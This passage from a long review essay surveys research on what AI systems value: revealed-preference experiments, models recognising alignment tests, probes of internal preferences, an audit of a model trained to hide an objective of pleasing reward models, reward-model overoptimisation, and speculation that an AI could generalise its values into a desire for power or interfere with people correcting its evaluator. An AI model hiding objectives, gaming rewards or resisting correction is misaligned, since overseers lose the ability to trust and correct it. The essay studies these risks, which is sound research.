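| Calls the model world-class | Calls it skilled | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | Mentions no sponsor or cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and the second shows that the models could have done better. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference, and neither did larger gaps in utility. The prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these coherent preferences don't act as incentives.

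A model might not believe that a sponsor exists, but it didn't ignore the stated consequences altogether, because it wrote worse when the prompt mentioned a harmful cause. Safety training could explain this difference, because it teaches models to react to harmful requests whether or not anyone would carry them out. Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may also suppress preferences when a model is working for a user. If so, the preferences might matter more where this training is weaker.

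To count as valuing an outcome, a planning system has to steer towards it, not just rank it highly. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment ranked outcomes consistently when asked, but didn't steer their writing towards the ones they ranked highest. Their rankings could still influence decisions in which a model explicitly compares possible results, such as when it gives advice on donations.

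An action can also be misleading evidence of values because it depends on beliefs too. A robot might take the route that breaks vases because it doesn't mind breakage, or because it wrongly expects the vases to survive. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separates these explanations in a small grid world where the researchers know the correct action. It estimates what the agent believes about its current state and which results it prefers, then checks whether its action follows from both, and finds that sometimes it doesn't. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities along with its decision, then work out which costs would best explain the decision. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for occasional random choices, so that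 a slip doesn't count as a preference.

### When a model recognises a test

A model's behaviour in a test is good evidence of its behaviour elsewhere only if the two are alike. Slama and colleagues note that models may realise a prompt comes from researchers, and cite earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised alignment tests.

Suppose a model leaks confidential data in 20% of the situations it classifies as real, but never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will see a leak in 2% of tests. If it also mistakes 10% of real situations for tests, it will leak data in 18% of real situations. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 2% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 18%.

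The opposite error is also possible, because a model that recognises an artificial scenario might treat it as fiction and do something it wouldn't do to a real person. Slama and colleagues say it is unclear how recognition would have affected their results.

It helps to make tests more realistic and to compare their results with records of ordinary use. Both are hard to do with the choice experiments, because it is implausible that answering "A" will save 1,000 people. Those experiments measure a model's stated preferences in plainly hypothetical cases.

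### Goals and plans inside small agents

Looking inside the network might avoid some of these problems. Researchers often use a probe, a simple statistical model trained to predict a fact from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but the network might not use it, so researchers also change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes. This check matters because a value found in one part of an agent may not guide its behaviour. The CoinRun agent's critic valued the end wall, but its actor ran straight through it.

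In an early success, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the upper right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified eleven channels in the agent's network that tracked the cheese's location. Each channel is a grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. When the researchers raised the numbers at a different place in the grid, the agent sometimes went to the matching place in the maze instead, as though the cheese were there.

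The intervention therefore changed the agent's target without retraining it. Its control was incomplete, partly because several channels carried the same information. The agent also pursued the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. The scores that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents' choices couldn't provide this kind of internal evidence.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence of planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's designers had given it no world model or search procedure. Probes of its internal activity could predict, for individual squares, the direction from which the agent would later step onto the square and the direction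 in which it would push a box off it. The agent formed these plans and revised them before acting. When the researchers wrote a different route into its activity, the agent often followed that route, even if it was longer.

This is strong evidence that training alone can produce something like plan search. But the intervention changed the agent's route and not its goal, since the agent still pushed boxes towards the marked squares. An internal plan can reveal what a system is about to do and perhaps suggest why, but the same plan could serve several goals.

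### Preferences inside language models

Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict a language model's fitted utilities from its activity as it read each outcome. In larger models, these probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The model could be representing how good each outcome is, or only its topic. If a model tends to prefer maths problems, a probe that detects maths will predict its choices.

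*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research report, tries to separate these possibilities in Google's Gemma-3-27B. The model repeatedly chose which of two tasks to do, and a probe learned to predict the utilities derived from those choices for 10,000 tasks. Its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.86 on new tasks and at 0.82 on topics left out of training. On left-out topics, the correlation was 0.35 for a program that used only the text of each task.

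The researchers then told Gemma that it loved or hated something, such as cheese. Gemma's choices changed, and the probe's scores changed with them, although the probe had never been trained on such instructions. If the probe had only detected topics, its scores should have stayed the same, because the tasks were the same.

Changing the activity had a weaker effect. The researchers strengthened the probe's direction while the model read one task and weakened it while the model read the other. This shifted the probability of choosing the first task by about 17%, and only for pairs where the model's choice already varied. A random direction had almost no effect. The probe's direction seems to influence choices, but other things in the network must matter a lot too.

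Gemma's preferences also depended on the character it was playing. The original probe predicted its choices fairly well when it played a practical Midwesterner or a lover of beauty, but when it played a sadist, the probe's predictions correlated slightly negatively with its choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) extends this approach to a larger Qwen model. If preferences belong to the character a model is playing, measuring them in its usual assistant character won't reveal what other characters would choose. Strengthening OpenAI's toxic persona feature could make GPT-4o misaligned. That feature had a larger effect on behaviour, but it concerned a broad tendency to misbehave rather than a ranking of outcomes.

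### Audits for hidden objectives

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find a preference that a model had learned to conceal, whereas the experiments so far looked for preferences that models had no particular reason to hide. They trained a language model on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in reward models, such as favouring recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors and to avoid admitting that it did so. The model also exploited errors left out of this later training, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models.

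Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective, using several methods that included searching the training data and analyzing the model with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find the objective.

The result is encouraging because the audit worked even though the model wouldn't disclose its objective. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents that described it. An objective that emerged from flawed rewards during long reinforcement learning might leave no such documents. The contest also didn't test whether the teams could remove the objective by editing what they found.

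Experiments that intervened on systems' internals have changed a small agent's target, another agent's plan, and a language model's choices between closely matched options. None of them isolated a mechanism in a language model that ranks outcomes across many subjects and determines what the model does.

### What agreement between the methods would establish

Suppose a language model that manages deliveries says it would rather deliver parcels intact than quickly. In realistic tasks, including some that it doesn't seem to recognise as tests, it also chooses slower routes to avoid breakages. Researchers then weaken one direction in its internal activity, and it stops stating the preference and starts choosing faster, rougher routes. Together, these results would be strong evidence that the model values intact parcels. They would show that the same internal process affects what it says and what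 it does, which neither its answers nor its actions could show alone.

The evidence would be weaker if the methods depended on each other. Researchers fitted the Gemma probe to the model's choices, so its ability to predict similar choices isn't surprising. The changed instructions and the direct interventions were better tests because the probe could easily have failed them.

Even if all three methods agreed completely, their result would apply only to the situations and characters that the researchers tested. It also wouldn't show how much speed the model would give up for each intact parcel, unless the tasks offered a wide enough range of trade-offs. And if every parcel in the tests contained books, all three methods could indicate that the model values intact parcels when it actually values undamaged boxes. To distinguish the two, the researchers would need to include a parcel whose contents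 can break inside an undamaged box.

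## What plan search does with an incomplete evaluator

A planner that values undamaged boxes instead of undamaged contents may do no harm when it chooses between two routes. If it compares thousands of plans, it is more likely to find one that keeps every box perfect and ruins the contents. The evaluator is the same in both cases, but a wider search finds more plans that it overrates.

This is a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The amount of harm depends on the kind of error in the measure.

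### Random errors

Suppose an evaluator's score for each plan is the plan's true value plus a random error. A plan can score highly because it is good, because the evaluator overrates it, or both. The plan with the highest score is therefore usually overrated, even if the evaluator's errors average out to zero.

If true value and error are independent and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the averages are as follows.

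| Plans compared | Score of the chosen plan | Its true value | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The error grows with search, but the true value grows just as fast. In general, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that each contributes to the increase in the evaluator's score in proportion to its variance. If the error had three times the variance of the true value, only a quarter of the increase would come from true value. Noise of this kind wastes much of the search, but more search still produces better plans.

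Other kinds of noise are worse. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors, where extreme values are very rare, as on a bell curve, from heavy-tailed errors, where they are more common. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, an extremely high score is nearly always due to an enormous error, so the chosen plan is no better on average than a random one, no matter how long the search runs.

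Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found score distributions consistent with light tails. That is encouraging, but their favourable result also assumes that errors are independent of true value, which they think is probably false in practice.

### Omitted features

An evaluator that leaves something out makes systematic errors. Suppose the robots in a warehouse can work for up to ten hours a night, spending *a* hours moving parcels and *b* hours on maintenance. The true value to the firm is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra hour of either kind is worth less than the one before, but the evaluator counts only *a*. At first the robots spend two hours on each task and stand idle for the other six.

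| Moving parcels (*a*) | Maintenance (*b*) | Evaluator's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |

The planner first uses the idle hours, which doubles the true value. After that, it can add to *a* only by taking from *b*. From the second row to the fifth, the score rises by about 2 and the true value falls by about 5. The best split, five hours of each, scores only 5, so the planner would choose the disastrous one instead.

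In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove when this has to happen. In their model, a person cares about *L* features of the world, but the evaluator counts only *J* < *L* of them. The person's utility *U* rises continuously with every feature, and the evaluator's score rises continuously with every feature it counts. Resources are limited, so a state *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises continuously with every feature. Each feature has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world so that the score approaches its upper limit, or grows without bound if it has no limit.

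The theorem requires that, for any level of utility *u*, the set of possible states with a utility of at least *u* is compact, which here means that it contains its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must be impossible or lead to a bad state. At least one omitted feature must also have a low enough minimum. If both conditions hold, optimisation eventually pushes utility down to *u* or below, whichever features the evaluator counts and however the robot searches. If the compactness condition fails, some incomplete evaluator allows a robot to optimise fully while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

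The warehouse meets the compactness condition if we measure hours on a logarithmic scale. The result also depends on the minimum time allowed for maintenance. If a safety rule required an hour of maintenance every night, the planner would stop at 9 and 1, and the firm would still be better off than at the start. The same would be true of any minimum above about 0.42 hours. The result depends on diminishing returns as well, because if every hour were worth the same in either use, taking time from maintenance would not reduce the total.

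Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but they can measure only some of these. Optimisation eventually reduced total utility below its starting level, whichever two of these features the evaluator counted.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), extends the worry to evaluators that a system learns from human choices. An untrained agent does little harm because it lacks the skill. A supremely capable agent that optimised an arbitrary objective would probably leave the world nearly worthless. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two baselines. They argue that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective about outcomes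 leads a sufficiently capable agent below that threshold, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

Their results also imply that the right limit on an agent's capabilities would prevent catastrophe and produce something valuable. In the warehouse, that limit would mean stopping at 8 and 2. But the evaluator's score rises steadily through that point, so someone watching only the score wouldn't know when to stop.

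### Extreme plans

An evaluator can also be accurate for ordinary plans and wrong about extreme ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where the longer ones are better. It may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model apologised more and more until its training collapsed.

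*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how a rare answer can become the dominant one. A language model gives each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and a third answer 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The evaluator's score *r* is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. If the third answer has that feature at full strength and the others lack it, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

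The evaluator looks useful at first because it ranks the two common answers correctly. Optimisation multiplies each answer's probability by e^(*r*/λ) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

| λ | Share of the third answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |
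| 0.01 | More than 99% | 0.40 |

Mild optimisation mainly replaces the second answer with the first, which is an improvement. Stronger optimisation replaces both with the third.

Some researchers find hope in such failures. A planner that pushes a learned evaluator far beyond its training data will pick plans that fit the evaluator's random faults, so they expect its behaviour to become incoherent before it can do organised harm. Critics reply that a planner can coherently pursue any fixed ranking, however odd. For example, it could consistently try to keep a sensor's reading high, regardless of what the sensor is supposed to measure. The apologising model supports the hopeful view, since it became useless instead of dangerous, but its reward model had an unusually crude fault.

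### Measurements of over-optimised reward models

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, to compare pairs of answers in place of people. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

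They then optimised against the smaller models in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a simple kind of plan search, a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the scores are used to train the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score first rose and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the original language model. This is the average of ln(*P*/*P*₀) over the optimised model's answers, where *P* is the probability that the optimised model gives an answer and *P*₀ is the probability that the original does. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the change in gold score was approximately

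R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

Here α controls the early improvement and β controls the later decline, and both depend on the method and the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-*n* would do best at *d* = α/2β = 2.5. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the peak would come at about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it in an experiment with up to 60,000.

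Well-behaved noise would slow the improvement without reversing it, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extreme answers. The decline was slower with larger reward models. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The experiment couldn't detect the gold model's own errors about what people want.

Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model learned to answer medical questions by being scored against a list of criteria. Its gold score on a different medical test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while its training score rose to 72%.

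*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the average reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 43 percentage points, although the answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon.

The agent in *What Broke & Why* (2026) earned points for searching, citing sources and using the right format, as well as for being correct. Its reward held at about 0.50 while its rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. These cases show that the problem still occurs with recent training methods, but not how common it is, because researchers are more likely to write about runs that go wrong.

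More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory predicts that the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. The reason for the logarithm is that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, so the data can't identify anything better than the best of those. As in the table of random errors, the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws increases.

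The prediction fitted the peak gold scores well, explaining 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model with noiseless comparisons, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. By this formula, increasing the data from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 25%. The formula also gives developers a rule of thumb. They should let *K* grow in line with ln *M*, because a smaller *K* wastes some of the data and a larger one risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues have not tested the rule with human judges or with full training of a language model. They only selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written.

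### When true value does not collapse

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that true reward was likely to rise and then fall across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards. But an imperfect evaluator doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an evaluator that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them all correctly, so more search can't make the result systematically worse. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which the true reward could rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover.

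Bounded errors also rule out a collapse. If the evaluator is never wrong by more than ε, the plan it ranks highest has a true value within 2ε of the best available, because at worst it overrates the chosen plan by ε and underrates the best plan by ε. But the bound has to hold for every plan the search could propose, and testing the evaluator on ordinary plans can't establish that. In the warehouse, the error is unbounded because ln *b* falls without limit as *b* approaches zero.

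A system can also be safe because it stays close to one that people already trust. If true value always lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that optimisation can't change its average by more than √(*K*/2), where *K* is the KL divergence from the trusted system. When *K* is 0.02, the average can fall by at most 0.1, however bad the evaluator is. When *K* is 2, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing, and choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a *K* of about 5.9. At the levels of optimisation that Gao and colleagues studied, safety therefore has to come mostly from the evaluator's accuracy.

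### Uncertainty about the evaluator

One remedy is to make the planner account for the possibility that its evaluator is wrong. Suppose the warehouse planner gives a 90% probability to ln *a* being the right score and 10% to ln *a* + ln *b*. It then maximises the average, ln *a* + 0.1 ln *b*, and chooses about 9.1 hours of moving parcels and 0.9 of maintenance. The true value of this plan is 2.11, which is well below the best possible but far above the result when the planner gave ln *a* a probability of 100%.

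The remedy works here because one of the planner's hypotheses includes maintenance. If they all left it out, uncertainty among the hypotheses wouldn't help. Developers face a similar problem when they train several reward models and distrust answers that the models score differently, because models trained on the same data can share a mistake. According to Aouad and colleagues, such ensembles and other pessimistic adjustments can reduce over-optimisation. But a planner that avoids plans its evaluators score differently will reject some good plans merely because they are unfamiliar.

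*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that optimisation changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. A confidence estimate that is accurate for the original system's answers may therefore be wrong for the optimised system's answers.

### Staying close to trusted behaviour

The penalty developers add for moving away from a model's original behaviour is usually β times the KL divergence, where β now sets the penalty's strength. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training earlier. It didn't improve the gold score for a given amount of divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

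The penalty can fail if errors have heavy tails. Suppose one in a million of a model's answers scores 100,000 points too high. If optimisation makes such answers a thousand times more common, they are still one in 1,000, but they raise the average score by about 100. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, so even a strong penalty would hardly discourage this. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. A bound wouldn't help in the warehouse, where the score never exceeds 10.

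Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a different restriction, in which the robot must leave every omitted feature as it found it. The warehouse planner would then keep maintenance at two hours and stop at a true value of 2.77. This restriction reliably avoids a collapse, but it rules out the best split, which needs more maintenance. It is also hard to implement, because the designers would have to protect features they hadn't thought to list.

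### Quantilisation

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, replaces the search for the best plan with a random choice among good ones. It starts from a trusted distribution *P* over plans, such as the plans that competent people make. In the exact definition from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), apart from ties, the planner assigns probability *P*(plan)/*q* to each plan that the evaluator ranks in the top fraction *q*, and zero to every other plan.

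No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under *P*, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of trusted behaviour. If one ordinary plan in 100,000 is disastrous and *q* is 1%, the chance of disaster is at most one in 1,000. The limit holds whatever mistakes the evaluator makes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is safer than choosing by a standard that might select the rotten one.

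The protection weakens with repetition. A planner that ran a one-in-1,000 risk in each of 1,000 independent decisions would have about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. The planner also can't find anything better than the best plans people already make, and a smaller *q* gives better plans but weakens the guarantee. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. People's past behaviour may be a poor guide when a system has powers that nobody has had before.

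*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that weakening optimisation across all of an agent's planning would reduce its performance too much to be worthwhile. It gives a more favourable assessment of training that ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon and relies on an overseer's approval for anything later. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), this training prevented language model agents from learning multi-step ways to game the reward. However, an overseer may not approve a good step whose benefits she can't foresee.

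### Aiming at a target

A planner can also aim for a particular amount instead of a maximum. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise, studies planners that try to make the expected total of some quantity equal a chosen target. A planner that had to reach at least the target could still maximise, but this one also misses the target if its expected total is too high. If its world model is correct, it can meet any target between the lowest and highest possible expected totals.

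Meeting the target on average isn't enough for safety. The warehouse planner could average eight hours a night of moving parcels by doing ten hours on four nights out of five and none on the fifth, which would leave no time for maintenance on most nights. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that has to restore Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could meet that target on average by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

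The project's algorithm therefore uses intermediate actions. At each step, it picks one action that would fall short of the current target or just meet it, and another that would meet or exceed it. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average outcome match the target, and then sets a suitable target for the next step. Usually many plans meet the target, so designers can add other criteria, such as avoiding large changes to the world. But someone has to choose a sensible target, and the method still needs those criteria to protect whatever the target leaves out.

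### Correcting the evaluator along the way

The designers could also change the evaluator while the planner works. When the warehouse reaches 8 and 2, an extra hour of maintenance is worth about four times as much as an extra hour of moving parcels. If the firm noticed this and told the planner to count only maintenance for a while, the planner would move towards 5 and 5, where the firm should stop it.

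Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeated corrections like this can guarantee improvement, even if the evaluator never counts all the features at once. The guarantee assumes that the robot gives up omitted features only when that helps it increase the counted ones, and that the person knows which features currently matter most. Without the first assumption, the robot might destroy something important for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice in the worst case would be to switch it off immediately.

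Reward models can benefit from similar updates. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink with each round. Corrections also have to come in time, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee fails if the robot changes the world faster than people can respond. It also fails if the robot interferes with people's ability to change its evaluator.

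## How valued outcomes change when concepts change or the system reflects

The outcomes a system values can change even if nobody corrects its evaluator. The evaluator ranks outcomes using the world model's descriptions of them, and a system that keeps learning will replace some of the concepts in those descriptions. A capable system might also examine its own goals and revise them.

### Attaching an old goal to new concepts

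In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature. It knows classical physics, so it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model without atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in its world model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of concepts a system uses to describe the world.

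Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the agent's model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the state of the world. The readings are only a proxy for that state, and the agent might manipulate them.

He proposes a translation instead. Suppose the old utility function *U* gives a number to each old state *o*. A map φ gives the probability that a new state *s* corresponds to each old one, and the new state's value is the average

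*U*_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) *U*(*o*)

De Blanc's program searches for φ together with a map in the opposite direction. It looks for the pair that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions about what actions do and what the sensors show.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program, with probabilities rounded. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the second square of the old corridor.

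| New square | Corresponding old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal is unchanged, as we would hope, but the other goal becomes blurred. The agent would now rather be sure of reaching the middle square than have a 40% chance of reaching square 2, and we can't tell from its old goal whether that is right.

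De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones. It also matches states by what they predict, which may not be what the designers care about. Suppose the warehouse robot's old model had one state for a parcel in good condition, which the robot recognised by the undamaged box. Its new model has one state for intact contents and another for contents that broke inside the box. If the old state fits both equally well, the translation gives both new states the same value.

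### A person's values under a better psychology

Skade describes a harder case, in which a system has a simple model of its overseer's mind with a component called "values" and cares about whatever those values favour. It then learns a much more detailed psychology, which has no such component but includes urges, desires that the overseer endorses on reflection, her beliefs about her own values, and what she will probably think about them later.

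A person might watch short videos until two in the morning, wish she didn't, believe that her work matters most to her, and decide ten years later that her family always mattered most. These could point in different directions, and the system's old goal doesn't determine which of them it should now serve.

The difficulty may lie in human values themselves, as well as in the system's first crude model of them. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a single human value isn't one part of the brain, one concept or one plan. For example, someone who meets an old friend may feel a brief warmth without resuming the habits that once made up the friendship. Heylighen similarly argues that the mechanisms behind our sense of value evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, so no single utility function can replace them.

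A cautious system could ask the overseer before acting on its new model, or go back to the old one. But it would first have to notice that its goal had become ambiguous, and it might not notice if its translation procedure always returns an answer.

### From a user's reply to the long-run future

A chatbot's evaluator might at first rank only the user's possible replies. *What Values May an AI Learn?* argues that a system that becomes superintelligent will instead rank whole histories of the universe, because it predicts further ahead, removes inconsistencies among its preferences, and reinterprets its goals as its concepts change.

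Predicting further ahead gives the evaluator more outcomes to rank, but doesn't determine how much weight the additional outcomes get. Suppose a satisfied user is worth one point. An evaluator that scores only the current conversation will rank replies the same way however far ahead the world model predicts. One that adds up satisfied users across 1,000 predicted conversations would favor a reply that upsets the present user if it satisfies two later ones. If no conversation in training affected any other, both evaluators would have earned the same reward.

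An evaluator that ranks entire histories may still give most weight to the near future. But even a small weight on the distant future could matter a lot in a very powerful system, because its other preferences might not depend on what happens then.

It is also unclear what some goals would mean when applied to the history of the universe. Skade points out that helpfulness is mainly a property of actions, so it is an odd thing to maximise on that scale. The system might conclude that it should do what people ask, or it might reshape people's minds to make them easier to help.

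Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* gives the most detailed account of how removing inconsistencies could widen a system's goals. In value systematisation, an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. Utilitarians, for example, start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. A child who likes winning games may grow into an adult who wants large-scale achievements.

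Ngo worries that an AI might do this with a mixture of good and bad values. If training had taught it to be curious, to seek access to more tools and to stockpile resources, it might combine these into a desire for power over the world. It might instead combine obedience and human morality into a wish to do what people would want under ideal conditions, which would be much better.

How far this goes depends on the balance between simplicity and what Ngo calls conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values. He doubts that a system would come to fill the universe with a tiny molecular shape, because that goal would be alien to its earlier values. Values can also narrow. If an AI learned to acquire resources and was then trained only where money was the sole resource, it might keep just the desire for money.

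Critics of Ngo's account ask why conflicting values would need a broader principle. A system could act on whichever value was stronger at the time, or learn exceptions, as chess players learn that the usual piece values don't hold in some positions. Ngo replies that separate rules often don't clearly determine what to do in new cases, and that a capable mind would notice this and try to fix it. This is a plausible motive for systematising, but Ngo admits that people rarely feel it about their taste in food. Consistency doesn't require breadth either, since a robot that cares only about tonight's parcels can be consistent.

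A system can also reinterpret a goal without changing its scope. When De Blanc's agent discovered a longer corridor, its goal was still to stand on one square. By contrast, a system that protects "the people here" might interpret that phrase as everyone in the building, or everyone its actions can reach. Each part of the argument therefore describes a way scope could widen, but whether it does depends on how the evaluator generalises.

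### Whether coherence leads to a fixed goal

A common argument is that advanced systems will end up with a single utility function because inconsistency wastes resources. Suppose a system prefers a horse to a kayak, a kayak to a parrot, and a parrot to a horse, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. If it starts with a horse, it will pay to exchange the horse for the parrot, the parrot for the kayak, and the kayak for the horse, which leaves it with the same horse and $3 less. A system without such cycles, and with suitably consistent preferences between gambles, chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of one utility function.

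A similar argument applies to goals that change over time. Suppose the warehouse system aims to keep a shelf by the door at night and by the wall during the day, and spends an hour moving it at each change of shift. If a spot in between is nearly as good for each shift, the day and night versions of the system both gain by leaving the shelf there. One version might instead find a way to stop the other from ever moving it again. Either way, the conflict gives the system a reason to settle on one stable goal.

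The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questions this conclusion in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022). The essay describes a common picture of advanced AI in which a "wrapper" directs all the system's abilities toward one goal that nothing the system learns can alter. Humans became far more capable than other apes without such a structure, and our goals change, often in ways we welcome.

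A system could rank every outcome without contradiction today and have a different, equally consistent ranking next year, so consistent preferences don't have to be fixed. A system that already has a permanent goal will have reason to protect it, but that doesn't explain how it acquired the goal. Whether a system has a fixed goal matters to nostalgebraist because a system without one might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion, as people are. A reply to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* agrees that moral uncertainty is likely in systems with complex training, but doubts that people could persuade a much smarter system.

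A system that understood Goodhart's law might avoid becoming a single-minded optimiser. Few people would agree to become a perfect maximiser of some formula, since the formula might leave out something they care about. The system's similar reluctance would last only until it was confident that it had the right formula, and a formula it judged right could still be wrong by our standards. But a system might also deliberately change its goals to make its promises more believable to those it bargains with.

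The cost argument is strongest when a system often meets situations that exploit its inconsistencies and can easily change itself. The horse owner loses nothing if nobody offers the swaps. So capable systems are probably under some pressure to become coherent, but how much depends on their circumstances, and the argument doesn't show that their goals will be permanent.

### Goals as models of how the world should be

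In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo proposes a different way to describe goals. A goal-model is like a world model, but it represents how the agent wants the world to be. A utility function is "global but shallow" because it gives every possible state a number, usually by combining a few simple features. A goal-model is "local but deep" because it describes the desired result in detail but contains little about how to compare distant alternatives.

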